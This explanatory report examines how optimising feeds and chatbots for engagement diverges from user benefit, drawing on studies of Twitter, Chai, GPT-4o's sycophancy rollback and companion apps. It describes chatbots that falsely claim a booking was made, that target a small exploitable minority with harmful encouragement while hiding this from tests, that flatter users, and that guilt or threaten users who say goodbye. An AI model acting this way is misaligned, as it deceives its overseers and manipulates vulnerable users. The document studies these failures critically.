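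If p rises and nothing else changes, every extra item reduces the user's benefit by W. But moreish content can also be better. If v̄ rose by the same amount as p, Eva's benefit would rise from 6 to a peak of 7 at p = 0.5, then fall while her viewing continued to grow. Engagement would be a good guide to her benefit only up to that peak, and the company would see nothing change when she passed it.

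A survey after each session could help tell the two feeds apart. Eva's satisfaction would tend to rise with session length and then fall if the feed is hard to stop, but would keep rising if the feed holds her interest.

She could also try to train the algorithm herself. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) gives the example of a listener who wants calm music while working but uses a service that gains from longer listening. If distracting music keeps her listening four times as long as calm music does, she has to refuse it more than three times out of four before the service gains more by offering calm music, even if she always accepts the calm music.

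The two-selves model shows that engagement and benefit can diverge, but not how far they diverge on any real platform. It also assumes that Eva correctly predicts how much she will gain from a visit, an assumption that favours companies. Allcott and colleagues found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, so a real user might keep returning to an app that leaves her worse off.

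### What Twitter users said about their feeds

Research on Twitter more directly compares what a ranking algorithm picks with what people say they want. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

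Overall, users rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the tweets in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the ratings vary). But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's, and those tweets were also much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with the chronological feed. So the ranking increased use but barely changed how much people wanted the tweets overall.

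The differences are small, and the overall result slightly favours the company. The audit also covered only one point in time, and its volunteers were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

The researchers then simulated a feed based on stated preferences by taking the ten tweets that each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's feed, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so it cannot show what a platform could do with its full supply, but it suggests a risk that people will ask for a feed that reinforces what they already believe.

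### Are people's answers any better?

A defender of engagement ranking could argue that surveys are worse evidence than behaviour, because people may not know what they want or may describe the person they would like to be. Some evidence supports this. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of news recommendations, compared 698 users' declared interests with what they clicked on. For 77% of them, the category they read most was among their declared interests. But of all the categories a user either declared or mainly read, on average only 23% were both declared and mainly read.

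People also leave out a lot when they describe what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 people to describe their ideal Bluesky feed. An AI interviewer then questioned some of them about details they might have missed. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built after the interview, and 29% preferred the one built from their initial description alone.

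Specific questions seem to work better. The film site MovieLens asked members to guess how they would rate particular films they hadn't seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found a correlation of 0.69 between these guesses and the members' later ratings. The correlation was 0.34 for the site's own recommender and 0.59 for the best of the stronger recommenders that the researchers trained. This comparison used only 551 guesses, because members left 98.8% of the prompts unanswered and most of the guesses had no later rating. People who can predict whether they will enjoy a film may still be bad at predicting whether they will regret an evening of short videos.

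People's answers may also be aspirational, which is harder to rule out. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied 20 young adults who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. When participants curated a feed for an imaginary person, it was higher in quality than one designed to maximise engagement. They may have been expressing their real values, or just their idea of what somebody ought to read. The limits in *Digital Addiction* are stronger evidence because people kept using them for weeks and were willing to pay for them.

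### Is coming back a better measure?

Another reply is that companies no longer rely on clicks and time spent. Zuckerberg said in a deposition reported by Fortune (2026) that time spent had been one of Meta's major engagement goals, but that the company had focused on other metrics since some time in 2017. However, Lanier showed jurors internal "milestones" in which daily Instagram use rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 by 2026. Zuckerberg denied that these milestones reflected an effort to maximise scrolling.

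Returning after a month is probably better evidence of value than watching one more video, because the user has had time to think about it. In the model, retention data would identify the very-hard-to-stop feed, since Eva abandons it. But she returns to any feed with a net benefit above zero, so she would keep returning to both the one worth 2 and the one worth 12. The company would learn that she gains something, but not how much. Outside the model, people also return because of habits and streaks. Someone who uses ChatGPT for work every morning and someone who can't fall asleep without talking to a companion app both count as daily active users.

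Frequent use can be good for people. A learner who practises Spanish every day probably gets more out of it than one who practises once a month, and a company that simply tried to reduce use would make its product worse for the daily learner. Minimising the time people regret is not a sufficient goal either because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, someone who never visits has nothing to regret.

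Retention is also difficult to optimise. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) explains that return visits are rare, come late and depend only partly on any one recommendation. Companies therefore look for earlier behaviour that predicts them. In the paper's data, saving items and engaging deeply with varied content predicted a lasting move from light to heavier use. Several shallower signals became negative predictors once the researchers controlled for how much content people had been shown.

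### Live tests of other targets

Pinterest tried a target of this kind in 2025 by training its ranking to predict whether people would return to things they had saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month A/B test with about 12 million users in each group, in which clicks on saved items that people had returned to rose by 0.95% to 1.42%. Returning to a saved recipe is a fairly plausible sign that it was useful, though it is still a form of engagement. Some researchers don't separate engagement from satisfaction. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a test on a video platform in which the number of watches lasting at least ten seconds rose by 15.81%, and presents this as a gain in both.

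Using people's survey answers to rank content may also make them more likely to return. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), several platforms had reported that predicted survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but there was no clear public evidence. Li, He and colleagues at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, have since published a live test of a ranking model trained partly on answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" (*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, 2026).

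The platform showed the question on about 0.5% of video views, and users responded less than 2% of the time. In a seven-day A/B test across two parts of the service, the new model raised the rate of "satisfied" answers by 0.9% and 0.5%, watch time by about 0.5%, and a seven-day retention measure by 0.04%. Satisfaction and engagement rose together, which is consistent with the industry's argument. But the question appeared while people were still watching, sometimes after only seven seconds, so it would not detect a person who liked every video but regretted spending two hours watching them.

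*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer experiment with more mixed results. For six months, 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X were randomly assigned to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, applied through a browser extension. The alternatives were meant to reduce political hostility or add reliable news rather than to follow users' stated preferences. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. Across the three platforms, people reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations. The X result suggests that a platform can change its usual ranking without losing use, while the survey result suggests that a feed designed to be better for society may be a little less pleasant to read.

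## How does training for engagement change what a chatbot says?

Unlike a social feed, which chooses among posts that other people have written, a chatbot writes its own replies, so a company that wants more engagement can change the wording of every reply a user reads. The company only has to record which replies users respond well to and train the chatbot on those records, without anyone writing flattering or teasing lines.

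### From a click to a reply

User signals reach the chatbot in four steps:

1. The company logs what users do after each reply. They give some signals on purpose, such as a thumbs-up or a star rating. They give others just by using the app, when they ask for a different reply, send another message or come back the next day.
2. It turns the signals into labels. A reply might get a 1 if the user carried on talking and a 0 if the user left.
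3. It trains a reward model on the labels. This is a second model, often a smaller one, which reads a conversation and a possible reply and estimates the chance that the reply would earn a 1.
4. It uses the scores, either to pick the best of several replies that the chatbot has drafted or to train the chatbot to write high-scoring replies more often.

The second step involves guesswork, because someone who stops writing may be bored or may have got their answer. It is also hard to tell which reply brought someone back, just as it is with recommendations in a feed, so a company may train on signals that arrive sooner and check later whether more people returned.

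Suppose Tom tells a companion app that his sister has not invited his girlfriend to her wedding, so he isn't going. The chatbot drafts four replies and the reward model scores them. (The numbers are invented, and the last column multiplies the two before it, which assumes that they are independent.)

| Draft reply | Tom keeps talking | Tom doesn't ask for another reply | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "That must hurt. Have you asked her why?" | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
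| B. "You're right not to go. She has never respected you." | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| C. "There's something about your sister I've been meaning to tell you." | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| D. "Sleep on it, and ring her tomorrow." | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.43 |

If the company labels replies only by whether the conversation continues, Tom gets reply C. If it labels them only by whether he accepts the reply, he gets D. If it uses both measures, he gets B, which takes his side against his sister. Nobody decided that the chatbot should take sides in family quarrels, and none of the scores depends on whether the sister had a reason.

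Picking among drafts leaves the chatbot itself as it was. Training changes it. In a common method, developers reward the chatbot for high scores but penalise it for drifting far from its original behaviour. In theory, the best response to this is to produce each reply with a probability proportional to

old probability × e^(score / β)

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If the chatbot was originally equally likely to write any of Tom's four replies, then with β = 0.1 it would write reply B 45% of the time. With β = 0.02 it would write B nearly 90% of the time and almost never D. Reply B scored only 0.05 higher than A, so hard training can turn a slight lean in what users reward into a fixed habit.

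The training described above produces one chatbot for everybody, but a developer can also adapt replies to each user during a conversation. *HumAIne-Chatbot* (Makridis, Fragiadakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype that builds a profile from typing speed, sentiment, session length and likes, and uses it to adjust the instructions given to the language model. The profiled version scored higher on satisfaction, but the evaluation used 50 synthetic personas instead of real users.

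### What happened when Chai selected for engagement

Chai, a companion app where people chat with characters who play friends, mentors or fictional figures, has published an unusually full account of training chatbots for engagement with real users. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) started from GPT-J, an open language model that is tiny by today's standards. They trained it further on novels because training on ordinary dialogue had made it bland.

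The reward model's training data contained 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a reply from the chatbot. The data also included how many messages the user sent afterwards, whether the user asked for a new reply, and any star rating. The chatbot then drafted four replies at every turn, and the app sent the one the reward model scored highest.

The company first compared versions over about twelve hours, measuring how many messages users sent per session. For the promising ones it ran a longer test, with at least 10,000 new users in each group, and counted how many were active on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. One such test compared three reward models with the same chatbot without any reward model:

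| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Replies regenerated | Retention on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User keeps talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of new users had been active on day 30 without a reward model, the best version would have raised that to about 13%.

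The reward model that lengthened conversations most produced the smallest gain in retention. Choosing replies that users did not reject barely lengthened conversations, but it brought back about twice as many extra users as that model did. So replies that keep someone talking do not necessarily bring the person back, which fits the finding that farewell hooks prolong chats while making people more inclined to quit. The ranking of the top two versions is less certain, since each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points either way.

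Star ratings were a poor guide. Users gave the full four stars to 84% of the replies they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four stars had no clear effect on conversation length. Records of what users did were more useful, especially in large numbers. Training on ten times as many examples added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length, whereas making the reward model ten times larger added 5. An app with many users therefore has an advantage that a rival cannot get just by using a bigger model.

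Cost and delay limited how many replies Chai could draft. Drafting 16 replies instead of four lengthened conversations by roughly another 14%, but costs rise in proportion to the number of drafts, and every second of added delay shortened conversations by about 3%.

The paper deserves some caution because the company tested its own product and the text is visibly unfinished, with an "X" in place of several numbers. The gain in conversation length is given as up to 70% in the abstract, but the largest gain in the results tables is 51%. Irvine and colleagues also assumed that people who stay longer and return are enjoying themselves, and did not ask whether they were better off.

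The evidence is also old. In 2023 the company planned to start a cycle of training the chatbot and the reward model in turn on the latest conversations. A later paper from the company, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), reported that drawing each reply at random from three small chatbots retained users better than GPT-3.5, a far larger OpenAI model. Neither paper shows what companion apps do now, but they establish that one app selected replies for engagement and that doing so increased engagement.

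### How a chatbot can learn whom to manipulate

Chai's experiment measured whether people stayed, but it gives little evidence of how the chatbot's replies changed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the replies, using simulated users, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its makers had already trained to be safe. The model talked to the simulated users, who gave thumbs up or down, and the researchers retrained it on the results and repeated the cycle.

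They chose four settings in which pleasing the user and helping the user come apart:

- In therapy-style chats, users wanted support for something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for giving it.
- In a booking task, the chatbot's booking tool failed, and users could not see the failure.
- Some users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, and rated the chatbot more highly afterwards if they did it and had a good time.
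- Others asked political questions that gave away their own views.

Within a few rounds the model was encouraging violence and drug use, playing down risks and agreeing with extreme political opinions. In the booking task it learned to claim it had made the booking. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded bad behaviour by the chatbot. This was unrealistic for therapy, since most people who ask for help with an addiction presumably do not want a chatbot to encourage it. In a later version, most of the therapy users were sensible and only a minority rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the model learned to identify them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and gave everyone else proper advice.

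Training leads to this strategy because it gets more thumbs-up than treating all users alike. Suppose 98 of 100 users give a thumbs-up only to good advice and the other two only to encouragement. Giving everyone good advice gets 98 thumbs-up, giving everyone encouragement gets two, and telling the two groups apart gets all 100. The size of the minority hardly matters, provided that the model can recognise its members and that training responds to the small extra reward.

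The researchers tried two remedies, and both were disappointing. Mixing in standard safety examples did not help much, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. The researchers also used another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the lying, but the model learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to spot.

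The change often did not show up in public tests for toxic language or for sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. When only 2% of the users were exploitable, the retrained model scored the same as the original. Adding safety data sometimes improved its scores without making it much safer. A general test is unlikely to include the kind of user the model has learned to treat differently.

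The researchers also had one of the models write out its reasoning before it replied. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reaches its answers, so this may not be why the model gave the advice. Either way, a company could not rely on the reasoning to reveal the harmful behaviour.

Language models played the users in these results, following the researchers' instructions. The descriptions of the exploitable users implied that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, although the effect persisted when the researchers removed that hint. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and training on longer ones was too unstable to be very informative. Williams and colleagues describe one setting, about trying harmful things, as unrealistic. The study shows what training will do if a few users reward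 bad advice, but not how many real users do so.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants in its experiments rated flattering replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. If real thumbs-up data follows the same pattern, Tom's reply B would score well with far more than 2% of users.

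### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI accidentally released something close to this in an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, which it finished rolling out on Friday 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had noticed the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

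OpenAI says it trains a model by having it write answers to a prompt, rating them with several reward signals, and making highly rated answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

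Adding predicted thumbs-up to the training signals could reward flattery over honesty, even if no one changes what counts as a good answer. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the old signals and 0.5 on predicted thumbs-up, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The flattering reply has the higher total once thumbs-up counts for more than half as much as the old signals.

OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and the update also altered how the model used memory and newer data. The company said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not publish a comparison of the model with and without the thumbs-up signal, so user feedback is a plausible but unproven main cause.

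Before launch, the new model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who chat with each model before release, said it felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the tests that could have stopped the launch measured it. Managers gave the evaluation and A/B test results more weight than the testers' unease and launched the model.

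An A/B test of this kind could not have caught the problem, because OpenAI's comparisons used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on measures of approval, just as the hard-to-stop video feed would do well in a test that counted videos watched.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat personality problems and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results look good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process, proposed an opt-in trial phase, and said it would give more weight to testers' impressions. The company did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up data.

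Later reporting made return visits look more important than OpenAI's account had suggested. In November 2025, The New York Times reported that the flattering version had won its A/B test partly because people who got it were more likely to come back each day. It also described an internal memo from October that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The goal is consistent with OpenAI's public position that it tracks return visits as a sign of usefulness and does not optimise for time spent. A company can have such a target without training on return visits, but the target still gives whoever decides which version to release a reason to prefer the one that people return to.

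*15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) summarises another Times report, from November 2026, about a document that an OpenAI employee had shared. According to the document, about 15% of ChatGPT conversations ask for life advice, and nearly half of those concern relationships and other personal conflicts. OpenAI's researchers warned that the advice can inflame emotions rather than resolve them. This seems very similar to a problem OpenAI described in 2025, but the document does not measure sycophancy, and inflammatory advice can have other causes.

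### What developers say they optimise for

The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that sets out how its models should behave, contains a rule headed "No other objectives". The rule bars the model from pursuing goals of its own, including "revenue or upsell" for OpenAI, but does not mention engagement. Neither developers nor users can override it. In the rule's example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model should say that the free plan may well be enough.

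It was also a rule for the model, and a chatbot can follow an instruction not to seek revenue and still flatter people, because its training rewarded flattery. It doesn't need a goal of keeping users to do this, and neither did GPT-4o. A promise to prevent such flattery has to cover what the company rewards in training.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, comes closer to that. It describes the same rule as a commitment to optimise replies for user benefit and "not revenue or non-beneficial time-on-site". This is a stronger promise, but it depends on deciding which time spent with ChatGPT benefits the user, and OpenAI doesn't explain there how it would do so.

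The newest version of the Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that this version arranges its guidance around five values and puts faithfulness to human intent first. The others are harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), so a chatbot that fostered dependence would conflict with this value.

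The new text also criticises a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The model should consider how users might feel on reflection, for instance about an angry email they are about to send, and may raise this with them. But it must not treat its guess about what they would eventually want as their decision. By that standard, Tom should get something like reply A. Mowshowitz, a commentator who compared the two versions, considers the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He regrets that it drops sections telling the model to love humanity and be curious, which OpenAI had classed as style guidance.

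He also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which puts more emphasis on character. The January 2026 version of the constitution is blunter about engagement than OpenAI's 2025 rule. It tells Claude not to flatter people or optimise for engagement or reliance, and says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about someone's wellbeing is. It accepts reliance if the user would endorse it on reflection. These are still statements of intent, and a reward signal that favoured agreeable answers could undermine them as easily as it undermined OpenAI's.

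Companies can also change the product around the model. OpenAI has set up an expert council on wellbeing and added break reminders that appear during long ChatGPT sessions. A reminder may help someone who has lost track of time, but it doesn't change what the chatbot says. Counting how often people see the reminders would not show whether they work. To find out, OpenAI would need to run an A/B test and also ask people later how they felt about the time they had spent.

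### What outsiders can check

OpenAI publishes the Spec, so anyone can read the rules and compare versions. Anyone with access to a model can also test how it behaves, for example by describing the same quarrel once as Tom and once as his sister, and seeing whether the chatbot tells each of them that they are right. OpenAI released a small set of test scenarios with its March 2026 post, chosen to cover as much of the Spec as possible. It reports that newer models comply better, but admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec and that the comparison slightly favours the newer models, because OpenAI judged older models by newer rules.

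Such tests are good at detecting a chatbot that flatters everyone. Williams and colleagues' results suggest they would be much worse at detecting one that flatters only certain people, particularly if it identifies them from months of stored conversations, which a tester's new account lacks. The researchers recommend inspecting replies to the kinds of users the model was trained on, which only the developer can do.

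The promises about training are the hardest to verify. X has published the weights in its feed formula, so outsiders can see how much a reply counts. OpenAI's account of the rollback names some of the reward signals but not their weights, so outsiders cannot tell whether a thumbs-up counts for more or less today than it did in April 2025. They also cannot see which measures decided an A/B test. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that people use ChatGPT more often, and for more kinds of task, the longer they have had it. This could be because the product became more useful or because training made it harder to stop using.

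## How do chatbots prolong conversations and bring users back?

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing the app, which gives the chatbot a chance to keep them talking. A goodbye also gives researchers a clear point to measure from, since the person had not intended to continue after it. Researchers have therefore studied chatbots' replies to goodbyes more than the other ways chatbots prolong conversations. Much less is known about the questions that keep a conversation going, or the messages that restart one days later.

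### How apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues measured how often people say goodbye by searching three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one of these expressions in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of those with the wellness companion Flourish and with a companion built for an earlier study. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, and more than half of the longest ones did. A company that acts on goodbyes will therefore mostly reach people in long sessions.

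For their audit, the researchers collected 200 replies to goodbyes from each of six companion apps, using the language model GPT-4o to write the user's messages. Two of the researchers then sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics. All the examples come from the apps except the one for ignoring the goodbye, which is invented.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
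| Premature exit: the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Emotional neglect: leaving hurts the chatbot | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | "So which film shall we talk about next?" | 3% |

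The shares add up to 107%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

The paper's abstract gives the share of manipulative replies as 43%, while its results section gives 37.4%. The lower figure matches the counts for each app, which total 374 manipulative replies out of 1,000 from the five apps that produced any. It also agrees with later accounts, including Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) and the notice for an April 2026 talk on the research by De Freitas and colleagues, which gives "over one-third". The paper does not explain the 43%, but leaving out Chai as well as Flourish gives that number, so it may come from an earlier analysis of fewer apps. If Flourish, which produced no manipulative replies, is included, the rate is 31% of all 1,200 replies.

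PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5%, Chai to 13.5% and Flourish to none. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal commitment to a social purpose, and was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras at the time. Its result shows that a companion app can avoid manipulating users who say goodbye, but one app is not enough to tell whether its purpose, its business model or its choice of language model made the difference.

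Chai's low rate of farewell hooks is a little surprising, because Chai had openly selected replies for engagement. Some hooks may come from how the characters are written rather than from the company's optimisation. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters, and Character.AI advertises millions of user-created characters. A character written as a jealous boyfriend will probably object to a goodbye even if the company did not intend it to.

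### Why people stay

De Freitas and colleagues then ran three online experiments with 3,458 American adults in total (the abstract gives 3,300), testing every tactic except ignoring the user's goodbye. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie, then sent it a farewell chosen from a short menu. Jessie replied with either a plain goodbye or one of five tactics taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or chat for up to ten more minutes.

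The table shows what they did next. Its last column comes from a separate experiment in which other people read either one of the same hooks or a plain reply, then rated how likely they would be to quit the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodbye | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
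| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five hooks kept people longer than a plain goodbye did. The paper's headline figure, a rise of up to 14 times in messages, is the increase from 0.23 to 3.60. In absolute terms, the most effective hook added about three and a half messages and 82 seconds. The ratio is large because most people who got a plain goodbye left without writing anything.

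To find out why people stayed, the researchers asked them how curious, angry, guilty or entertained they had felt when they read the reply, and tested whether these feelings explained the extra use. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out hook. Anger explained some of the extra messages and words after every hook but none of the extra time, which is consistent with people sending quick, angry replies. Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the extra use.

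The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that had continued. In 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the person replied politely, often taking care not to hurt the chatbot's feelings. One participant, whom Jessie had pretended to grab by the arm, offered to come back after eight that evening. Others told Jessie that it was creepy. Much of what a company would record as engagement after these hooks was people trying to leave.

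A second experiment, with a nationally representative sample of 1,160, tested only the fear-of-missing-out hook. It worked as well after five minutes as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to depend on an established relationship. People who received it were clearly more curious than those who got a plain goodbye, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more. This is good evidence against the idea that they stayed because the conversation had become more fun.

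These experiments probably show the direction of the effect better than its size in daily life. The researchers paid participants to chat and told them when to say goodbye, so participants had no pressing reason to leave. The researchers also measured only the minutes after a single farewell, so they cannot tell whether a hook makes someone more or less likely to open the app the next day.

### What the hooks cost a company

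The third experiment tested whether hooks damage the company that uses them. Its 1,137 participants, also a nationally representative sample, each read one exchange with a fictional app. They rated their intention to quit and how likely they were to speak badly of the app, and judged whether the company was liable and whether it deserved to be sued.

Restraint and emotional neglect made all four ratings worse. Pressure to respond increased people's intention to quit and to complain, while the premature-exit line only made the company seem more liable. The fear-of-missing-out hook had no significant effect on any of the four ratings, though people rated it more manipulative than a plain reply.

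The teaser held people longest and did the company the least harm. A company that compared its farewells on both session length and complaints would keep the teaser and drop the begging and arm-grabbing, so consumer backlash may remove only the crudest tactics. The evidence of harm to the company comes from stated intentions about an imaginary app, but some backlash was spontaneous. After the first experiment, a participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, where other people called their own chatbots clingy and possessive, and one said the exchange reminded them of an abusive former partner.

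### Companions that resist a break-up

A user may also want to end the whole relationship with a companion, which is harder to study in a short experiment. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (September 2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Nearly all were aged 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats, prompted by a diary that asked about moments such as bedtime conversations. Six had formed the relationship with a general assistant not sold as a romantic partner, such as ChatGPT or Claude.

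One woman had a Character.AI companion that another user had modelled on a mentally ill character from a book. It insulted her and told her to change out of the dress she had chosen for a party. When she wanted to break up, it threatened suicide. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her enough to put her off trying another AI relationship. Another participant decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed the support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision. When she logged in again years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her.

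Other companions demanded effort from their users. One asked a woman every morning whether she really loved him, and did not accept her answer. Another participant, who used an app called BIMOBIMO, described arguments in which her companion angrily blocked her and she had to win him back. These arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay for more. The study provides no evidence that the company designed the arguments to sell messages. But a company that charges by the message earns more when arguments lead users to send more messages, so it has little financial reason to stop its characters from starting them.

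Chen and Hiniker call such tactics relationship-based deceptive patterns, which they define as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. The polite replies to Jessie matter because a chatbot can turn good habits among people, such as reassuring a hurt friend or making up after a row, into extra use without offering anything in return.

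Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, in *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, divide the concept into seven kinds:

- baiting users into arguments
- isolating them from other people
- manufacturing intimacy, for example by treating an ordinary remark as a brave confession
- coaxing them endlessly to continue
- asking them for care
- validating them excessively
- gaslighting, or making them doubt their own judgement

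Researchers drew on interviews about AI romance, the complete ChatGPT histories of 85 teenagers and young adults, and test conversations with Character.AI characters. In one of their examples of coaxing, a user worries about breaking a nine o'clock curfew, and the AI companion replies that a few more minutes won't hurt.

General assistants coax people more mildly. Hiniker and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Claude frequently praised a request, answered it, and then offered more, such as other ways to cook potatoes or a visual summary of what they had just explained. Some of these offers are useful. Chatbots also ask some questions because they need the answer to do the task, such as whether the cook has an oven, while other questions only add another turn. The researchers do not report how often either kind occurs, and a company that measures engagement by counting messages would include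 both.

Both papers can show that these patterns exist, but not how common they are. Sixteen volunteers, some of whom had already posted about their relationships online, chose which excerpts to share. They also valued some of the behaviour that the researchers criticise. One woman felt less lonely on a trip because her companion pretended to have eaten at a restaurant nearby. For her, the fiction was part of the product. The case against a companion is easier to make when the user has asked it to stop, as another participant did when hers kept sexualising ordinary scenes such as making dinner.

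### Chatbots that write first

Some chatbots also contact people who have left. A chatbot can write a new reminder based on what the user has told it, whereas a language-learning app has to choose from a stock of reminders.

Two of Chen and Hiniker's participants described messages that their AI companions had sent them. One had told her Character.AI companion about her real boyfriend, but called him her "boy best friend" to keep the companion calm. When she travelled to see him, she got phone notifications from the companion asking why she was with someone else. The other participant used a Chinese app, Maoxiang, whose companion wrote to her from time to time. She suspected that the platform was partly trying to nudge her into chatting, but she still came to feel that the companion needed her because it could only feel alive while they talked.

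In July 2025 Business Insider reported on leaked guidelines for contractors who were training Meta's customisable chatbots to message users first and refer back to earlier conversations. A chatbot could follow up only within 14 days of a conversation the user had started, and only if the user had sent it at least five messages. If the user ignored the first follow-up, the chatbot had to stop. These rules limit unwanted messages, but they also direct the messages at people who have already shown interest, as a company trying to increase retention would do anyway.

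Assistants can message users first for more practical reasons. ChatGPT lets users schedule tasks, such as a reminder at a set time. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Pulse, initially for its highest-paying individual subscribers. Pulse does research overnight based on a user's past chats, feedback and, if connected, email and calendar, then presents the results as cards in the morning.

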